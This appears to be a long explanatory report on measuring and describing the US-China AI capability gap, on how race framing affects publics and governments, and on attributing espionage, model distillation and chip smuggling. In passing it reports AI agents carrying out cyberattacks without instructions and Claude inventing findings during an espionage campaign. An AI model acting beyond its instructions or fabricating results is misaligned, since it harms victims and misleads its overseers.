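CAISI's researchers assumed that each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of a correct answer is then σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The researchers found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 tests, and converted them into points. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the leading American model, scored 1,260. Every extra 200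 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model.

The gap varied widely between subjects. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96% in one mathematics competition, but on a test CAISI had kept secret, which involved moving software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. DeepSeek's own published tests made its model look only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked ones that favoured American models.

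CAISI's mandate is still relevant, because NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as a key part of efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". But other researchers also suspect that public tests overstate Chinese models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. Private tests can understate Chinese models' abilities, because testers often run the models through outside companies that may host them badly.

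| Measurement | What the researchers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and best closed models, on many tests | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The best open-weight and best closed models, on hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
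| CAISI, May 2026 | The best public Chinese and American models, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, on many tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

### Writing the claim correctly

Even the last two rows cover only models that the researchers could test. American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap may be larger, although a Chinese company could also have an unreleased model.

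A lag in months also does not measure cost. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full run cost roughly $85 with the older Anthropic models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's. A criminal gang might prefer a weaker model that it can run 70 times for the same money. The lag does not account for chips either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on paper, but its software is still unstable and poorly documented. A company that trains a good model on American chips has not shown it could do the same on Chinese ones.

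A lag of eight months means a Chinese model matches an American model that is eight months old. It doesn't mean that China needs eight months to catch up, because by the time a Chinese company matches today's best American model, American companies will probably have released a better one.

"China is four months behind in AI" is therefore wrong as a summary of either Epoch's May finding or AISI's. Someone who wants to describe the national gap could write:

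In spring 2026, the best Chinese model that US government testers had examined performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. The tests covered five subjects. The Chinese model was nearly level in mathematics but much further behind in software engineering.

A writer who is worried about cyberattacks should use AISI's finding and keep its limits:

In July 2026, British government testers found that two Chinese models that anyone can download were roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

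Both versions should include their dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3 less than three months after CAISI published its evaluation, and by October the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index was GLM-5.3, which neither institute had tested for these results.

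## How framing affects the public, researchers and the rival state

A writer can accurately describe an eight-month American lead in AI as a narrow margin in a race or as time to test models properly. Advocates of restraint believe the choice affects which policies the public supports, whether researchers cooperate and what China's government decides. Researchers have studied the public through experiments, but the evidence on scientists and Beijing consists mostly of surveys, anecdotes and mathematical models.

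### The arms race experiment of 2018

The best-known experiment is now eight years old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describe how they showed everyone a short text. It said that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. They then divided people at random into four groups of about 500:

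- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalist group read that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China. A quotation from a leaked White House memo said that "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to winning.
- The war-risk group read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, which could lead to accidents involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk was quoted as calling competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
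- The common humanity group read the same warning about accidents, followed by a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

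Only the war-risk message clearly changed people's answers. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, which seems to be the relative fall in the average answer. That average dropped by about 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed, however, was 46% in the war-risk group and 49% in the control group, while the share who disagreed was 20% and 14% respectively (*Appendix B*).

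The nationalist message had no clear effect, although it made the kind of claim that worries critics of the race narrative. About 48% of people who read about a Chinese Manhattan Project wanted more military investment, slightly fewer than in the control group. The message may have added little because all participants, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning.

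That shared introduction is also the experiment's main limitation. Because the control group read about an "AI arms race" too, the experiment measured only the effect of adding a further argument to the phrase, not the effect of the phrase itself.

The war-risk result may also be a fluke. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two questions, making six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The common humanity group read the same paragraph about accidents, and about 50% of them still wanted more investment. Musk's talk of a world war may explain why the two groups differed, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning.

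People in the experiment did not see the two policies as alternatives, which may be its most useful lesson for speakers. Across the whole sample, support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (−0.05). In the war-risk group the correlation was still very weak, at −0.12 (*Appendix C*). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who thinks an arms build-up would make cooperation harder has to explain why, because the public will not assume it.

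### Newer experiments

More recent experiments have tested related questions, but not this one. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This suggests that framing can change people's views on AI policy, at least immediately after reading a message, but the messages were not about China.

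In a much larger study published in July 2026, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the better one. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

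People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strong in the United States but weak enough in China that it could be due to chance. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control because of their countries' competitive position.

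The experiment varied the content of the policies but included nothing about a rival, so it shows what people want from regulation, not whether talk of a race would change their minds. Respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Politicians and officials mostly come from this group, so they may be more receptive than the public to arguments for speed, including talk of a race.

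*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the website LessWrong, describes the only randomised test to use a US-China AI crisis. The 42 participants came from a LessWrong channel on the messaging app Telegram. About half of them first imagined being a US president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Those who had imagined the crisis gave higher estimates, which is the opposite of what one would expect if talk of conflict simply made people hostile. But with about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced this result. The test also measured how likely people thought cooperation was, not whether they wanted it.

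A spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found a much larger shift. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that 39% of 3,128 American adults supported developing AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when the pollsters asked people to suppose that another country was already developing such weapons.

This question changed a supposed fact, not just the wording used to describe it, and people can reasonably want a weapon more once a rival has it. The result still matters for capability claims, because a false report that a rival is building a weapon could raise support just as a true one would. Axios also added its own framing by naming China in its headline, although it reported that the question referred only to "another country".

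Warnings about danger may not always reduce support for military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to what the researchers expected. Some may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own country must have it. The survey found a correlation and did not test the effect of a message, so it does not contradict Zhang and Dafoe. But it gives people who warn about AI a reason to test their warnings before assuming that fear leads to restraint.

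### Why a poll is not a test of framing

Pollsters usually ask everyone the same question, so their results don't show how people would have answered a different one. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would need to split people at random, ask half whether they want stricter AI rules, and ask the other half the same question with a line about China added. Any difference too large to be chance would be due to that line.

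Public support for American leadership in AI can look stronger or weaker depending on how a poll words the question and which answers are counted together. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. 72% chose 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10, which RAND labelled "critical to U.S. national interest". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 people a similar question with answer options in words, and 43% said American leadership was extremely or very important while 34% said it was somewhat important. A headline writer could truthfully report either that most Americans care about leading in AI or that fewer than half care a great deal.

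In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules, even at the risk of losing the lead. A year earlier, most voters in another of the company's surveys had supported protecting America's lead and slowing China's progress. The results are compatible, since people can want both stricter rules and the lead, and still prefer one when they have to choose.

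The April poll is good evidence against some politicians' claim that voters would reject safety rules if they understood the competition with China. It does not show that the China argument has no effect, because every respondent heard that argument before answering. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, by Change Research, reported that 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Comparing the two results would not isolate the argument's effect, because the company asked this question a year earlier and worded it differently, and few people object to something described as safe and fair.

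Groups with a stake in AI policy also commission polls, and the findings tend to suit them. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents artists and musicians whose work AI threatens, paid for a survey in early 2026. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than leading China. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, asked which was the greater risk, and more people chose Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI than rapid American development. Under the heading "How to use this data", the group advises readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions". Asking people to rank two dangers cannot show that a message about one of them changes their support for restrictions.

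A fairer method is to let people hear both sides. In a University of Maryland survey on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, Americans considered the objection that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, compared with 74% to 81% for the arguments in favour. Many people found the argument about enemies convincing on its own, but 74% favoured a treaty in the end.

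Polls can also measure what people believe before anyone tries to persuade them. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, though most technical comparisons put the best American models several months ahead. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar misperception in an earlier survey. They asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. 46% rated the American work above average or better, and 53% said the same of the Chinese work. They suggested that media stories about China catching up might be responsible, and called for experiments on the effect of accurate information. Such an experiment would be cheap and would test whether careful capability claims make people less fearful.

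### Scientists and the political climate

The most-cited evidence about researchers is a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2023. It drew responses from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

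The survey followed several years of investigations. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Several of these cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. Xie and colleagues measured how scientists felt after these investigations and in the wider political climate. They did not ask about talk of an AI race, and they finished collecting answers before ChatGPT's release.

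The survey also had no comparison group, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer it. The fears respondents reported still matter, because prosecutions can end careers, and talk about "China" as a single opponent could plausibly make colleagues more suspicious of anyone with Chinese connections. But the 72% figure is not evidence of how a newspaper article about an AI race affects scientists.

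Other evidence suggests that cooperation can survive harsh language. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation broke down. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019. Five meetings between leading AI scientists have produced joint statements on matters such as AI systems that copy themselves. In Singapore in 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of priorities for safety research.

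Li credits private funding and long-standing personal ties for these meetings. But the meetings involve a few committed people, and those most discouraged by politics may never have joined. Li also describes a gap between the Americans who attend and the analysts who advise Congress on competition with China. Race rhetoric might therefore do little to stop researchers from meeting, but could still make officials less willing to listen to them.

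The Brookings and Tsinghua talks produced a glossary that lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Negotiators can use it to check whether the other side means the same thing by a word before they argue about it, and neither country has to change its policy to do so.

### How race language reaches Beijing

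Xiao Qian, at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in China, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race language harms relations. If each country believes the other's gain is its own loss, Xiao argues, policymakers will interpret even precautions as hostile. For example, Beijing might see an American rule requiring companies to guard their models more closely as preparation for a conflict. Anyone who proposes cooperation then risks seeming to give something away.

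Xiao's most specific concern is that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. AI systems can fail in ways that look deliberate, and they act so quickly that officials may have little time to investigate. Suppose the OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks without instructions in 2026 had broken into a Chinese ministry. Officials who had spent years hearing that America wanted to dominate the world through AI would have found it harder to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

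This account is plausible, but it is one scholar's argument and does not document how any Chinese official reacted to any American statement. The complaint about the AI Action Plan that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in 2025 is closer to evidence of such a reaction. Transformer goes further and says that the race narrative appears to be distorting debates about AI governance in both countries. A single remark is too little evidence for that claim about China. The remark does not identify a safety rule that officials dropped, and safety advocates in China might have lost the same arguments because of competition between Chinese companies.

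The best-documented case of American words provoking a Chinese decision is China's move against Nvidia's H20 chip after Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark. China gave something up by making this move, which makes it better evidence than an angry statement from a spokesperson. But China already wanted to rely less on American chips, so Lutnick may only have affected the timing. He was also boasting about Chinese dependence rather than saying that the two countries are in a race, so a speaker who avoids every racing metaphor could still cause this kind of offence.

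The dialogue agreed in September 2026 counts against the simplest argument for restraint, that hostile language makes agreement impossible. The American government had called AI a race for more than a year, yet the two presidents agreed to official talks and a channel for reporting incidents. Li had warned in an essay that such a framework might not be possible under the Trump administration. A shared fear of accidents may have mattered more than the rhetoric.

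The language may have done harm even though the governments reached an agreement. Had they spoken with more restraint, they might have agreed sooner or settled more, but nobody can observe that alternative. The commentators in China who explained the American request for talks as fear of losing still treated a cooperative step as a move in a contest, much as Xiao's argument predicts. The two governments used different names for the dialogue, which let each present it at home in the terms it preferred and may have made agreement easier. The different names could cause problems later if negotiators find that they disagree about which systems they are discussing.

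Xiao recommends small steps over a grand bargain. These include joint exercises on AI failures, talks on terminology and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. The new channel resembles the last of these. If it works, it could reduce the danger of misread accidents even without a change in how either government speaks in public.

### What models of a race imply for speakers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's influential paper *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race in which several teams try to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

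Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore does better by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to reduce its own safety to Δ/*e* to stay in front.

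Enmity strongly affects safety in this model. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 1 and the technology stays the same, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If public language makes leaders regard a rival's success as a catastrophe, the model supports the advice to avoid such language. But the model assumes a level of enmity and does not show that speeches can change it.

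Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. This seems to be an argument for secrecy, or at least for saying less about how far behind China is. The reason is that a team that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to gamble. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what the teams knew before. For two teams with enmity of 0.5, the model's equations give these average chances of disaster:

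| What each team knows | Capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | Capability matters a lot (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but no real company is ignorant of its own abilities, so the realistic choice is between the last two rows. Learning about the rival raises the danger slightly when capability matters a lot, and lowers it when cutting corners matters more. The model therefore doesn't give a general reason to withhold accurate information about Chinese AI.

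It does give a reason to avoid exaggeration. Suppose enmity is again 0.5 and the leader's real lead is 0.4. If the leader knows this, it will choose a safety level of 0.8. If analysts wrongly convince it that the lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20% to 80% for no benefit.

Later work suggests that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the gap is fairly small, the state behind may deploy it while still behind, and the risk to both falls if it catches up. News that China is catching up could therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending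 on how hostile the two governments are to each other.

In the same model, when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, researchers who make those technologies safer can encourage states to use them, which may cancel out the benefit.

All these models leave out things that matter in practice. In Armstrong's, the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot negotiate, copy each other's work or answer to a regulator. The models are mainly useful for showing which beliefs a speaker would have to change to make a race more dangerous. A claim about a rival's progress affects beliefs about Δ, while a claim about what the rival would do with victory affects *e*.

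### What would show that rhetoric changes a rival's policy

Researchers would need to separate the effects of American rhetoric from those of American actions to show that the rhetoric changes Chinese policy. The AI Action Plan described AI development as a race and also announced policies on exports, data centres and military AI. Even an immediate response from Beijing would not have shown whether the language or the policies caused it. American officials also tend to speak more harshly after a Chinese success, so harsh words and faster Chinese development could coincide even if neither caused the other.

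An experiment could begin with the Chinese public, since Lundgren and Tallberg were able to survey 2,036 people there about AI regulation. Researchers could give random groups the same description of American AI policy, with or without the line about a race for global dominance, then ask whether China should require safety tests that would slow its own companies. A third group that read nothing about America would show whether the policies themselves had an effect. Respondents might be wary of criticising official policy, so the researchers would need to rely on differences between the groups rather than on any single answer.

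Ordinary citizens do not set Chinese AI policy, so a more important version of the study would involve people who advise the government. Researchers could ask scholars at universities and state think tanks to assess a draft safety rule after reading one of the American texts. A few hundred participants would be enough to detect a moderate effect, but many scholars might refuse to take part or might guess the study's purpose.

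Even that would measure advice, not decisions. To study decisions, researchers could collect American statements that came with no new policy, such as campaign speeches. They could choose in advance which Chinese actions to track, such as changes to testing rules, state spending on large computing centres and orders to share chips. They could then compare the months after widely translated statements with the months after similar statements that Chinese media ignored. If Chinese policy shifted only after the translated statements, and American policy had not changed in the meantime, rhetoric would be a likely cause.

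The most convincing evidence would still be internal Chinese documents that cited American talk of a race, and earlier drafts showing that officials had planned something else. Historians sometimes find such records decades later. Until then, interviews with Chinese officials and advisers could at least establish whether the remark in Shanghai described a common experience or one person's frustration.

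## Reporting espionage, chip smuggling and model copying

When an AI company finds that somebody has used its model to break into a government agency, it has to decide what to tell the public about who was responsible. "Chinese hackers did this" and "the Chinese government did this" are different accusations, with several possibilities in between.

### Degrees of state responsibility

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks. He thought analysts spent too long trying to trace the machines behind an attack, when officials often needed to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?" A simple version of such a spectrum has five degrees:

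| Degree | What the government did | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing, or it tried to prevent the act | Records that link the act to particular people or a company |
| Tolerated | It knew about the act and could have stopped it, but did not | Signs that officials knew, such as complaints they received, and that they had the power to act |
| Encouraged | It praised, paid for or rewarded such acts | Grants, prizes or policies that reward them |
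| Ordered | Officials told someone to do it | Messages, contracts or testimony about this particular act |
| Carried out | Its own employees did it as part of their jobs | The identity of the people and of their employer |

A traced computer may identify a company, but only evidence about officials can show what officials knew or wanted.

International law sets a high threshold for attributing a private group's acts to a state. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, an act counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, explains that tolerating, encouraging or even funding hackers is not enough. Most courts and scholars require "effective control",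 which means that the state controlled the specific operation throughout and could have stopped it. A minority would accept "overall control", which means that the state supports an organised group and helps plan its activities. This test would cover more groups that act on a state's behalf, but it might still not cover loosely connected hackers.

A government can deserve blame for an act that is not legally its own. The European lawyers think a state must at least stop an ongoing attack from its own networks. If there is evidence for both claims, a speaker can therefore say "Beijing knew about this and let it continue" without calling it an act of the Chinese state.

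Chen and colleagues also distinguish technical attribution, which establishes where an attack came from and how it worked, from the political decision to blame someone publicly. AI companies are well placed to do the technical work because they hold the account records. They usually know much less about who gives orders inside a foreign government.

### The GTG-1002 espionage report

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the operation to a "Chinese state-sponsored group", which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on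 work.

Anthropic described the stages of the operation at length but did not explain why it linked the group to the Chinese state. In a shorter post with the same title, it wrote that it made this judgement "with high confidence", but the full report leaves out the confidence level and states the link as fact. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers or which organisations they had targeted.

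The full report does contain some hints that a state was behind the attack. The attackers were collecting intelligence, apparently passed their access on to other teams, and worked on a scale that Anthropic associates with states. But Anthropic warned that AI could now let groups with less experience and money carry out attacks of this size. If so, scale is becoming weaker evidence of state involvement. "State-sponsored" is also imprecise, since it could describe a contractor with a government grant or a team following orders.

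The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no "indicators of compromise", technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems, according to CyberScoop. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* made the same criticism and pointed out that investigators usually publish them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. LeCun worked for a competitor of Anthropic, and his suspicion about its motives was not evidence that the attack never happened.

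Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". He could have said the same whether or not the Chinese state was responsible, because Anthropic had published no evidence that he needed to rebut.

Anthropic was more open about other matters. It reported that Claude had invented some of its findings during the attacks, which made the AI look less formidable. A day after publication, it also corrected its claim that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The corrected figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Outsiders had no comparable way to find a mistake in the attribution to the Chinese state. Anthropic may well have been right about that, but a journalist who repeats the claim should present it as the company's judgement.

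### The distillation allegations

The allegations that Chinese companies copied American models began as a suspicion. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The US agencies' advisory that September added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

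Anthropic explained much more of its reasoning than it had for GTG-1002. It linked accounts to companies through network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders could judge whether the methods were sensible but could not check how well it had applied them.

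Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the total. These counts do not measure how much the answers improved the companies' models. Anthropic nonetheless claimed that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that this strengthened the case for export controls.

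The NSA, CISA and FBI published further details in September. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies listed the skills each company had tried to copy and disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of obtaining data through distillation. Outsiders can test the accusation of copying only indirectly, by downloading the Chinese companies' open-weight models and looking for response patterns typical of Claude or GPT. A match would suggest copying but not prove it, because a developer can pick up Claude's answers from the public internet without opening an account.

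There is also disagreement about what the companies did wrong. Both Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations within a longer debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI trained models on OpenAI's output, as Engadget notes. Calling this "theft" therefore assumes an answer to an open legal question. It is more precise to write that a company allegedly broke the terms of service and used false accounts to get around a ban.

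The agencies said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, but not that it gave orders, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out. There is little doubt that it was aware in the later months. Before a summit planned for May 2026, TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, so some officials had certainly heard of them by then. The agencies' claim is informative only if officials knew earlier, or knew more than Anthropic had already made public.

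After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", La Nación (2026) reported. Her answer was about the whole country and did not address whether employees of six companies had opened false accounts.

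### Prosecutions for chip smuggling

American prosecutors have published better evidence about chip smuggling, because they have to prove their case in court. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to court documents, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, helped by more than $50 million from China. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that the group used a company posing as a property business and got 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China before agents stopped further shipments.

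A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than a company's blog post, because the defendant admits the crime to a judge and faces prison for it. The Florida charges were only allegations when prosecutors announced them, but defendants in such cases can see the evidence and challenge it before a jury. Outsiders can read the public court filings.

The cases provide much less evidence about the Chinese state. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants exported chips without a licence, but not who would use them. A payment from China shows where the buyer's money was, but it does not show that a ministry sent it. Chinese officials may still have been involved even though they do not appear in the charges, since prosecutors had little need to look for them.

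The Justice Department called the Texas network "China-linked", which is fair for a group that sent chips there. The US attorney in the case went further, saying that the country that controlled these chips would control AI technology, and therefore the future. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. The smugglers had still broken the law, but US officials disagreed about how dangerous the chips were. Summing up the two cases as "China smuggles American chips" would repeat the US attorney's framing and leave out the Americans who took part.

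### How companies' acts became China's

The three agencies had accused six named companies, but many journalists named China instead. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names China in both its headline and its first sentence. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names China in the headline and "Chinese AI companies" in the first sentence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes the copying to China.

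Lack of space does not explain this, because Bloomberg's headline *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) named two of the companies and was three words shorter than Defense One's.

Some writers also attributed more responsibility to the state than their sources had. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* acknowledged that the agencies had not said the companies acted with the government's "blessing", but suggested that readers could infer this, which turns a claim that the government knew into a claim that it approved. The same article described "the Chinese" as sending questions to American models, which blames a whole people for what a few companies did.

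Officials did something similar in a State Department cable, which mentioned Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise concerns about "adversaries'" distillation, according to TechRadar. Governments usually use "adversary" for a hostile state, so the word implies a judgement about Beijing that the evidence against the companies does not support. A Lawfare commentary argued from history, saying that China had spent 20 years "pillaging intellectual property". Past state-backed theft is a good reason to investigate whether officials were involved again, but it can't show that they were.

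Headlines about GTG-1002 erred in the other direction. Anthropic had accused a state-sponsored group, but The Star's headline mentioned only "Chinese hackers" and SecureWorld (2025) wrote of "China-Linked Hackers", so readers might have assumed the hackers were ordinary criminals. The Star's headline also said that China had "refuted" the claim, which means disproved it, but Lin had only rejected it.

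### When to tell victims or governments first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for true information whose spread can cause harm. For example, a detailed description of a software flaw helps the software's owners fix it, but also helps criminals exploit it. Reports of hostile acts can also expose victims whose systems are still open to attack, or informants inside a foreign company.

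Information about how investigators identified the culprit is the hardest case, because the public needs it to judge the accusation but the culprit can use it to avoid detection next time. If Anthropic had published every trace that linked GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, the group could have avoided leaving them in its next operation.

In the September advisory, the agencies suggested that American companies move suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them, Help Net Security reports. The advisory was public, so the six companies could read the suggestion too. The agencies may have decided that reaching every American developer was worth losing some secrecy, or hoped that the copiers would start to distrust the answers they received.

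Victims should hear before the public when they can still protect themselves, and software makers should when they can fix a flaw. Governments should also hear before the public when they need time to make arrests, or when only they can check whether a foreign state was involved. Anthropic followed roughly this order with GTG-1002, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations and the authorities as it investigated, then going public about two months after it detected the operation. In the Texas smuggling case, the court kept the guilty plea secret for about two months while investigators pursued other suspects.

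Both delays ended. Anyone who withholds a finding should decide in advance what will end the delay, such as a repair, an arrest or a fixed date. Otherwise, officials can keep postponing publication because the finding would embarrass them.

An approaching summit is a weaker reason to wait. The agencies published their advisory weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet, and Amodei's essay came out the same month. The two governments still agreed to an AI dialogue.

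### What secrecy costs the public

When people can't check an accusation, they tend to judge it by how much they trust the accuser. LeCun's reply to the senator shows how quickly an argument about evidence can become one about motives. Keeping the evidence secret also helps guilty governments, because they can issue the same denial as innocent ones, and it harms innocent companies, which can't answer evidence they haven't seen.

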